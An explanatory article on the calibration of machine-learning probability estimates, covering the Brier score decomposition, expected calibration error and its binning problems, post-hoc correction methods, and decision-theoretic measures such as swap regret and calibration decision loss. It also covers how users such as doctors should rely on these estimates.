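# Calibration, uncertainty estimates and reliance on machine-learning predictions

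## What do calibration, uncertainty and reliance mean?

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to models that estimate, for example, the chance that a patient has a disease. Such a model often advises a person who makes the final decision. A doctor weighs the estimate against what she knows of the patient and chooses a treatment. How well she chooses depends on both the quality of the estimate and how she uses it. The terms for describing the estimate come mostly from statistics, and many of the terms for describing the doctor's behaviour come from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who work with automated machines.

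### Calibration

A probabilistic prediction gives an event a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), explained calibration with a forecaster who announces the chance of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when he put the chance close to 30%, and the same holds for every other value he uses. On a graph of observed frequency against stated probability, his results fall on the diagonal. The probability that a person or model gives is called their confidence. It can be confidence in an outcome (rain tomorrow) or confidence that their own answer is right.

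Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so one day's weather cannot show whether a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain was right. The definition requires only a record of what the forecaster said and what then happened, not a "true" probability of rain for next Tuesday. Defining that probability would mean picking out a set of days identical to Tuesday in every relevant respect, and Dawid doubted that anyone could do this or that two forecasters would agree on the set.

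Calibration has to be checked against a record of forecasts and outcomes, because a forecaster cannot establish it by introspection. Dawid proved that anyone whose daily forecasts obey the laws of probability must be certain that he will turn out well calibrated, even when his past results are terrible. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of rational belief. For people who use forecasts, it means that a forecaster's confidence in his own calibration is no evidence that he is calibrated.

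### Two calibrated forecasters

Dawid cites studies in which experienced weather forecasters do quite well on this test. But he warns that a forecaster who looked up how often it rains in Denver and announced that figure every morning would also pass.

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ in how much they help someone make decisions. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. Forecaster A gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill. Forecaster B gives 50 patients a 10% chance, and 5 of them are ill; B gives the other 50 a 90% chance, and 45 of them are ill. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who has only A's forecasts can do no better than treat everybody or nobody, because every patient has the same forecast. Which she should do depends on her decision threshold, the probability above which the benefits of treatment outweigh its drawbacks. With B's forecasts,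 she can treat only the 50 patients at 90%, which reaches 45 of the 50 ill patients and spares 45 of the 50 healthy ones unnecessary treatment.

Resolution is how far the stated probabilities separate cases with different outcome rates. B's forecasts have resolution, but A's have none because A always states the base rate (the overall frequency of the event).

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both properties in a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A is off by 0.5 on every patient, so A's score is 0.5² = 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on 90 patients, which adds 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and by 0.9 on the other 10, which adds 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. The total is 9, and dividing by 100 patients gives B a score of 0.09.

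A forecaster also gets her lowest, and so best, expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes a patient has a 10% chance of illness and reports q, her expected score is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which is lowest at q = 0.1. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it, with the terms renamed:

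Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the cases into groups that received the same stated probability.

- Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all cases.
- Resolution is the squared gap between the observed frequency in each group and the base rate, averaged in the same way.
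- Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A has one group, and its observed frequency equals the base rate, so the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. B's observed frequencies are 10% and 90%. Each is 0.4 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 and the sum is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09.

Another forecaster, C, sorts the patients exactly as B does but is underconfident, predicting 30% where B predicts 10% and 70% where B predicts 90%. C is miscalibrated by 0.2 in both groups, which adds a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04.

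| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 10% or 90% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 30% or 70% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

C's row also shows why the formula works. Siegert derives it by comparing three sets of forecasts: the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts corrected to the observed frequencies, and the base rate alone. Correcting C's forecasts gives B's, which score 0.09, and replacing them with the base rate gives A's, which score 0.25. C's calibration error is the amount by which the correction would lower C's score, 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04. C's resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts score lower than the base rate, 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

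So the miscalibrated C scores better than the calibrated A, and C's fault is much easier to repair than A's. Anyone with a record of C's past forecasts can read 30% as 10% and 70% as 90%. Relabelling can't help A in this way, because A gave all 100 patients the same number. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to forecast verification, state that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot add resolution. To add resolution, the forecaster needs better information or a better way of using what she has.

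Calibration is therefore weak evidence of expertise. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) support this point with a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The procedures that achieve this adjust each day's forecast using past forecasts and outcomes, and require no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that one should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

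The third term of the Brier score, base-rate uncertainty, depends on the patients and not on the forecaster's skill, so Brier scores allow a fair comparison between forecasters only when they have forecast the same cases. If a disease affects 1% of people, a forecaster who gives everyone a 1% risk scores 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. That score is much better than B's 0.09, even though this forecaster has not distinguished sick people from healthy ones.

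These quantities go by several names, which causes confusion. Meteorologists often say "reliability" for calibration, but in Siegert's formula "reliability" means the calibration error, so a reliability of zero is perfect. Foster and Hart subtract resolution from base-rate uncertainty to get a "refinement score", which is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 for B. Unlike resolution, this score is better when it is lower. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that this refinement loss was once called "sharpness", and at one time "resolution" as well. There are also several ways to measure calibration error, and not all of them square the gaps.

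### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and a forecast of 50% could reflect either or both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the randomness of the outcome given the available inputs, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that the field had long treated uncertainty as almost the same thing as probability, and that safety requirements in practical applications helped make the distinction between the two kinds important.

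Suppose A and B are both models, and only B's inputs include a blood test. Then 50% may be the best estimate that A's inputs allow, however many patients its developers train it on, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. If A's inputs include the blood test too, but its training data held too few patients to show what the result means, the uncertainty is epistemic. A outputs 50% and is calibrated in both cases.

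The first of these cases also shows that "irreducible" is a relative term. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something new and adding it to the inputs can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the usual example of pure chance. For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, writing about engineering risk in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), the label depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes even the link between "epistemic" and "reducible".

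### Trust and reliance

A doctor's trust in a forecast is different from her decision to act on it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. In studies of advice, reliance means acting on the advice.

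Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

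Reliance here means how often a user adopts the model's advice when it differs from her own answer. These cases are the most informative because a user's decision doesn't show the model's influence when the two answers match. For example, a doctor who already thinks a patient is ill would act the same way without a model's output that supports her view.

Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Earlier automation researchers called the corresponding failures misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a more recent case of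 over-reliance, in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

A doctor can avoid over-relying on a model by always ignoring it, or avoid under-relying on it by always following it. Appropriate reliance, as researchers call it, is harder because the user has to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The standard is demanding because it uses the outcome to decide which advice was right. For example, a doctor who treats the 5 healthy patients to whom B gave 90% has accepted wrong advice and so has over-relied. But the forecast was calibrated and she may have had nothing else to go on, so it is not obvious that she did anything wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that the field has no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance.

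### Why users see a confidence figure

Knowing that a model is right about 90% of the time gives a doctor reason to take it seriously in general, but it doesn't help her find the 10% of cases in which it is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, use this to argue for showing a confidence figure with each prediction. In theory, they write, people should follow the model where its confidence is high and use their own judgment where it is low. In their experiments, they told participants how many times out of 10 the model's prediction was correct on similar individuals. They checked beforehand that their models' probabilities matched the outcomes, since otherwise the message would have been false.

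Zhang and colleagues aim for "trust calibration", which they distinguish from simply raising trust. Showing people a high accuracy score can make them accept more of a model's advice, whether good or bad. Trust calibration describes how well a user's trust matches what the system can do, and it may be confused with the calibration of the model's probabilities. Users may still trust a model far too much when its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

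Case-by-case guidance also requires more than B provides. If B reports its more likely answer together with its confidence in that answer, a 10% chance of illness becomes "healthy, 90% confident" and a 90% chance becomes "ill, 90% confident". B separates the ill from the healthy very well, but the doctor sees the same 90% beside every patient. B's confidence in its own answers therefore has no resolution, and the doctor cannot use it to decide when to follow the advice and when to look again. Another model might be right on all 60 of the patients where it reports 100% confidence and on 30 of the 40 where it reports 75%. That model is also calibrated and also gets 90 patients out of 100 right, but the doctor can see which 40 patients include all of its errors.

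## How is calibration measured and corrected?

The forecasters above used only one or two probabilities each, so counting the outcomes at each probability was enough to check their calibration. A machine-learning model may give one patient a probability of 0.7132 and the next 0.7140, and never output either number again. Researchers therefore group similar probabilities before comparing them with outcomes, and the measured calibration depends on the grouping.

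### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits it to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into intervals called bins, and each case goes into the bin that contains its confidence. The bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases. Each bin has a bar whose height is the share of its cases that are positive. If the model is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent only a few cases.

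Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. Unlike the calibration error in Murphy's formula, ECE does not square the gaps, so forecaster C's error is 0.2 instead of 0.04.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, because underestimates and overestimates in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of its cases a probability of 0.7, and 90% of them turn out positive. It gives the other half 0.8, and 60% of them turn out positive. If one bin holds all the cases, the average confidence and the observed frequency are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each probability, the gap in each bin is 0.2, so ECE is 0.2.

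In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data this cancellation can only make the error look smaller than it is. They also corrected an image classifier's confidence and measured its calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

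Finer bins, however, hold fewer cases, which can make ECE overstate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.7 to all 10 cases in a bin, the bin shows a gap unless exactly 7 are positive. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11, compared with about 0.01 for a bin of 1,000 cases. Because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions in different bins do not cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model and found that ECE with 15 equal-width bins consistently showed a substantial error. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results. An ECE figure therefore means little without the number of cases, the number of bins and the binning method.

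### Calibration of the top answer and of every class

When a model chooses among several answers, researchers also have to decide which probabilities to check. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that predicts a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. If it makes this prediction for 100 patients, of whom 50 have a benign tumour, 30 have the aggressive cancer and 20 have something else, its top answer is right half the time, as predicted. Its top-answer calibration is therefore perfect, even though the aggressive cancer is three times as common as the predicted 10%.

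Calibration of every class requires the stated probability of each condition to match its frequency. Full calibration is stricter still, because it requires the frequencies to match among cases that received the same list of probabilities. Much of the machine-learning literature reports only top-answer calibration. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept the model's answer, but a doctor who wants to rule out cancer needs the other probabilities to be calibrated too.

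### Four ways to correct the probabilities

Post-hoc calibration methods correct a model's outputs without retraining it. They use a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on to fit a rule that turns each output into a corrected probability. They then apply the rule to new cases. This works only if the new cases resemble the calibration set.

Histogram binning is the simplest method. It sorts the calibration set into bins and replaces every output in a bin with that bin's share of positive cases. In the example above, 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. With little data these shares are unreliable, and their chance error, about 0.11 in a bin of 10 cases, carries over into the corrected probabilities. According to Kumar and colleagues, the number of cases the method needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision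 Model in an Afternoon* (2026) includes a safeguard of at least ten cases per bin, but a bin of that size can still have a large error.

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data, but never gives a higher output a lower corrected probability. It sorts the cases by the model's output and starts with each case's own outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the method merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Five cases with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 end up with 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A calibration set this small is risky, because two positive cases at the top are enough for the method to give similar future cases a probability of 1. When the model has the order wrong, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.8, isotonic regression merges the groups and gives everyone 0.75, which is calibrated but has no resolution.

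Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead of steps. It starts from the model's logit z, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and higher probabilities have positive logits. The corrected probability is

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. The method chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened and, like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. Estimating two parameters takes far less data than estimating a separate frequency for every bin, but with very few cases the estimates are still noisy and can make a good model worse. The method also assumes a particular curve shape, and more data will not fix the error if that shape is wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025)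 describes the method as particularly effective for support vector machines and boosted trees, two older kinds of classifier whose outputs have an S-shaped distortion.

Temperature scaling simplifies Platt scaling to one parameter. It divides the logit by a temperature, again chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. For example, a logit of 3 gives a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95. A temperature of 2 reduces the logit to 1.5 and the probability to σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. Temperatures above 1 pull probabilities towards 50%, which suits an overconfident model, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. For the underconfident forecaster C, a temperature of about 0.39 turns 70% into 90% and 30% into 10%, which match B's forecasts.

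In the binary case, temperature scaling does not change the ranking of cases, because dividing every logit by the same positive T preserves their order. Resolution also stays the same, so the method corrects the probabilities without adding information about any patient. It can still change decisions. A doctor who treats above a threshold of 0.9 would treat the patient at 0.95, but not after the correction to 0.82.

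Temperature scaling never changes a model's top answer, but with three or more classes it can change which cases look most certain. For example, if one case has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% and another has 58%, 42% and 0%, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 46% in the first case and 54% in the second.

Temperature scaling works best of the four methods with a small calibration set because its single parameter is hard to overfit. But having only one parameter also limits what it can correct. For example, a binary output of 50% stays at 50% at every temperature, even if only 30% of those cases are positive. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained to give extra weight to one class. The outputs of these models clustered around two peaks, which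 rescaling could not correct.

### How well calibrated are classifiers?

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) prompted much of the modern interest in these methods. Earlier work had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, but Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes had a top-answer ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.013, histogram binning to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050.

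Guo and colleagues offered a partial explanation for poor calibration. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one network, the log loss on new images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that depth and width were the cause.

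They also found that a more flexible correction could make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which adjusts each class's logit using the logits of all the others, raised the same network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, but the calibration set held only 5,000 images.

The 2017 finding no longer holds for image classifiers in general. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet and found the recent ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the recent models, classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so the recent model had the lower error after correction.

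These corrections stopped helping when the images changed greatly. When Hekler and colleagues tested another recent model, EVA, on heavily corrupted pictures, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the uncorrected model's underconfidence. A correction learned on clean images removes that underconfidence in advance, so it can no longer offset the effect of corruption. A hospital that corrects a model using data from last year's patients could have the same problem if its patients or equipment change.

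Correction methods give less consistent results on tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records). In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) applied five of them to 21 classifiers on two-class problems. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of instances, while beta calibration, a related but more flexible method, improved it in 67.1%. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score on average but made log loss slightly worse. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 could explain the difference, because log loss is infinite when they are wrong. Several of the strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any correction.

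The study also shows why ECE alone is a poor way to rank models. On a related measure, a "classifier" that gives every case the base rate, like forecaster A, had the best average rank. Errors in estimating ECE can also mislead researchers. Roelofs and colleagues found that standard ECE and a more careful estimate of the true error picked the same correction method for only three of ten image classifiers.

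*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by comparing Brier scores before and after correction. Relabelling cannot add resolution, so any improvement must come from lower calibration error. If the correction merges cases that were worth separating, the score gets worse. The benchmark covers nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model and measures how often each method outperforms the others, including the option of leaving the model uncorrected.

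The benefit of correction varied widely. On two-class tabular problems with older kinds of model, the best methods outperformed about 60% of the alternatives, and the uncorrected model outperformed about 50%. On two-class image problems, the best method outperformed more than 80%, and the uncorrected model fewer than 20%. Methods that fit smooth curves generally did better than those that use bins, and Platt scaling and beta calibration were among the three best two-class methods overall. With more than two classes, the best method was a version of matrix scaling with penalties that prevent the overfitting Guo and colleagues had seen.

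The good result for Platt scaling seems to conflict with Manokhin and Grønhaug's. One possible reason is that they took the calibration set out of the training data, so their corrected models learned from fewer cases. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of the correction. Implementation also matters, since in CalArena Platt scaling did well on logits but made some models worse when applied directly to probabilities, as a popular software library does. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* found isotonic regression best for four of five models, but it used a single dataset, which is weak evidence against the wider pattern. Comparing a model's Brier score with and without correction on fresh cases shows whether to keep the original outputs when deploying it.

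### Replacements for ECE

Some proposed replacements for ECE avoid bins but still estimate the quantity that ECE is meant to measure. SmoothECE averages over nearby confidence values and sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that SmoothECE's diagrams leave out sharpness, a quantity close to resolution, so it is hard to see what a correction method has sacrificed.

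In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the same name for estimating calibration error. It fits a correction on part of the data and measures how much the correction improves predictions on the rest. Relabelling a calibrated model's outputs cannot improve them, so on average the measured gain does not exceed the true error. To test the method against a known true error, they generated new outcomes for real classifiers from known probabilities. Most of the two-class estimators that used the same cases for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for V-ECE and its variants.

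For estimating the ordinary two-class ECE, V-ECE was no more accurate overall than using 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. It was clearly more accurate with three or more classes, but even then its estimate was typically only about 70% of the true error. Because V-ECE tends to underestimate the error, a small value is not strong evidence that a model is calibrated.

Other researchers question whether ECE measures the right thing. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a forecaster who predicts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Without bins, ECE is about 0.5. Ten equal-width bins separate the two values and give the same result, but 15 bins put them together and give 0. Yet changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster perfectly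 calibrated. The distance to calibration, an alternative measure, is the average change needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts, which is only 0.0001 in this case.

The smaller figure would not help someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, because she would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe the conflict in general terms. A small ECE limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts, but in many practical cases a finite sample is not enough to estimate ECE reliably. Distance to calibration can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, but a small value does not limit those losses.

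Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that checks calibration over intervals of forecasts and, they argue, has both strengths. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) argues that this measure's guarantee is incomplete unless one accepts a measure that needs more data, and proposes an alternative. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a third measure. The three papers disagree partly over which losses a calibration measure should rule out, which depends on how people act on the forecasts.

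## What does calibration guarantee to someone who acts on predictions?

A calibration error does harm when it leads someone to choose a worse action. The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

### The decision threshold

The doctor may treat or not, and the patient may be ill or healthy, so there are four possible results, each with its own payoff. Two differences between these payoffs settle the choice:

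- g is the gain from treating an ill patient instead of leaving her untreated.
- h is the harm from treating a healthy patient instead of leaving her alone.

If the probability of illness is p, treating has the higher expected payoff when pg is greater than (1 − p)h. Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

t = h / (g + h)

Suppose a doctor gains 7 by treating a patient who needs treatment and does harm of 3 by treating one who doesn't. She should treat when the probability that the patient needs treatment is above 0.3. If the gain and the harm are both 5, her threshold is 0.5. Doctors with different payoffs can use the same forecasts, and the forecaster does not need to know the payoffs.

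### Taking a calibrated score at face value

Suppose the doctor knows nothing about her patients except the model's score, the probability it gives to illness. She cannot tell apart patients with the same score, so her best policy is to treat all of them or none of them. Treating them all is better if the share who are ill is above her threshold. If the scores are calibrated, that share equals the score, so she can compare the score with her threshold.

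*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that also covers miscalibrated models. The best rule that uses only the score corrects each score to its observed frequency and then applies the threshold.

The argument also works in reverse. If only 20% of the patients with a score of 0.4 are ill, any doctor with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 treats them when she would do better not to. Every miscalibrated score differs from the actual frequency of the outcome, and some possible user has a threshold between the two. So predictions are calibrated exactly when no user who sees only the score, whatever her payoffs, could gain by remapping the scores (such as reading 0.4 as 0.2). The gain from the best remapping is called swap regret, and the equivalence between calibration and having no swap regret goes back to work by Foster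 and Vohra in the 1990s.

### What a miscalibrated score costs

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a model that gives half of all cases a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The true rates are 0.2 and 0.8, so ECE is 0.2. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each score is on the same side of 0.5 as the true rate.

A user with a threshold of 0.3 does lose. She treats the patients at 0.4, although only 20% of them are ill. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a formula for the regret from miscalibration at each score:

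regret = (g + h) × |true rate − t| if correcting the score would change the decision, and 0 otherwise

With a gain of 7 and a harm of 3, the regret is 10 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 1 for each patient at 0.4. A direct calculation gives the same regret, since treating such a patient has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1. The patients at 0.6 add no regret because she is right to treat them. They make up half of all patients, so the average regret is 0.5 per patient.

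She could also keep the original scores and move her threshold. If she treats only patients with scores above 0.5, she makes the same decisions as she would with corrected scores. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this works if the true rate never falls as the score rises. Finding the new threshold takes the same data as correcting the scores, so moving it saves no effort. It can fail when the model ranks patients in the wrong order. In the earlier example, 90% of cases at 0.7 and 60% of cases at 0.8 were positive. A doctor whose threshold is a true rate of 75% should treat the patients at 0.7 and not those at 0.8, but no single cut-off on the original score does that.

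### Calibration Decision Loss

The regret in Hu and Wu's example depends on the user, but a model's provider may not know who the users are. Hu and Wu therefore define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the largest average gain that any user could get from having the scores corrected. The maximum is over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, including those with more than two actions. The payoffs need a limit because doubling them all would double the loss.

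In their example, the user who can lose the most from miscalibration has three actions. Suppose a doctor earns 1 for a right diagnosis, 0 for a wrong one and 0.61 for referring the patient to a colleague. According to the scores, her own diagnosis would be right 60% of the time, so she refers everyone and earns 0.61. With corrected scores she would diagnose every patient herself and earn 0.8 on average, so miscalibration lowers her payoff by 0.19. As the payoff for referral approaches 0.6, the loss approaches 0.2. No other payoffs make the loss larger, so the CDL is 0.2.

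The CDL equals ECE in this case, but in general Hu and Wu prove only that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The factor of 2 is needed because the loss from a wrong decision can be larger than the error in the score. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of 0.499 when 60% are ill, which makes ECE about 0.1. A doctor who gains 1 for each right diagnosis calls everyone healthy and is right 40% of the time. With corrected scores, she would call everyone ill and be right 60% of the time, so she loses an average of 0.2 per patient, about twice the ECE.

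The CDL can also be far below ECE. Suppose a model uses 100 equally common scores, spaced one percentage point apart, and each is one point too high. ECE is 0.01, but by Hu and Wu's calculation the CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0008. A user choosing between two actions has one threshold, so the error changes her decision for at most about one score in a hundred. For that score, the true rate is within a point of her threshold, so the wrong action lowers her expected payoff only slightly.

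The true ECE therefore gives a conservative bound on how much a user can lose to miscalibration. If it is 0.02, no user can lose more than 4% of the range of her payoffs, and most users may lose much less. But an estimate based on a few wide bins can be lower than the true ECE, and a bound calculated from it would then be too low.

### U-calibration

A guarantee weaker than calibration is enough for some users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) requires only that every user with bounded payoffs do about as well with the forecasts as she would if the forecaster had announced the base rate every time. Computer scientists call the shortfall against such a fixed benchmark external regret.

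A good Brier score does not guarantee even this much. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill. A model gives 20 patients a score of 0.51, and 8 of them are ill. It gives the other 80 a score of 0.025, and 2 of them are ill. Its Brier score is 0.07, which is better than the 0.09 from giving every patient the base rate of 0.1. But a doctor who wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, and calls patients ill when their score is above 0.5, would get 86 right. Calling everyone healthy would get 90 right.

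Calibrated forecasts always pass the U-calibration test, and some miscalibrated ones do too. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who gives 0.75 whenever an event will happen and 0.25 whenever it will not, where the event happens half the time. Every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant forecast of 0.5. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 treats everyone, including the half of her patients at 0.25, none of whom is ill. She would also have treated everyone if she had used the base rate, so she loses nothing by the U-calibration test. But by the regret formula, she loses an average of 0.1 × (g + h) per patient compared with using corrected scores.

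One reason to accept the weaker guarantee is that a forecaster can reach it faster. Kleinberg and colleagues study a forecaster who learns as outcomes arrive and must perform well on any sequence of them. In the worst case, her total calibration error must grow faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, but she can keep every user's external regret to about that square root.

The introduction to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) raises the question of whether this faster rate means giving up on low swap regret. Hu and Wu show that it does not for yes-or-no events. Their procedure's total CDL grows only slightly faster than the square root, so the stronger guarantee is now available at nearly the same rate. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) raises the separate concern that some users could do better than the square-root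 rate by running their own learning algorithm, which gives them a reason to ignore the public forecast.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration would serve every user, but the amount of data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) propose that the provider instead specify a set of loss functions (payoffs with the sign reversed) and calibrate for the users who have them. A user then checks whether her own loss function is in the set.

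Their condition, decision calibration, compares two averages. One is the loss that a user would calculate in advance by treating the predictions as true probabilities, and the other is the loss she actually incurs. The two must match for every loss function in the set, combined with every decision rule that is best for some member of the set. A user in the set then has two guarantees:

- None of the other users' decision rules would serve her better than her own.
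- She can work out her average loss before any outcomes are known. This matters to a hospital that never learns what happened to some of its patients.

In this framework, weaker kinds of calibration are enough for some decision-makers. Top-answer calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or answer "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. Calibrating every class separately is enough for people who decide about one class at a time. In the earlier tumour example, the top answer was calibrated, but the predicted chance of aggressive cancer was 10% when it should have been 30%. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the chance is above 20% would wrongly skip it.

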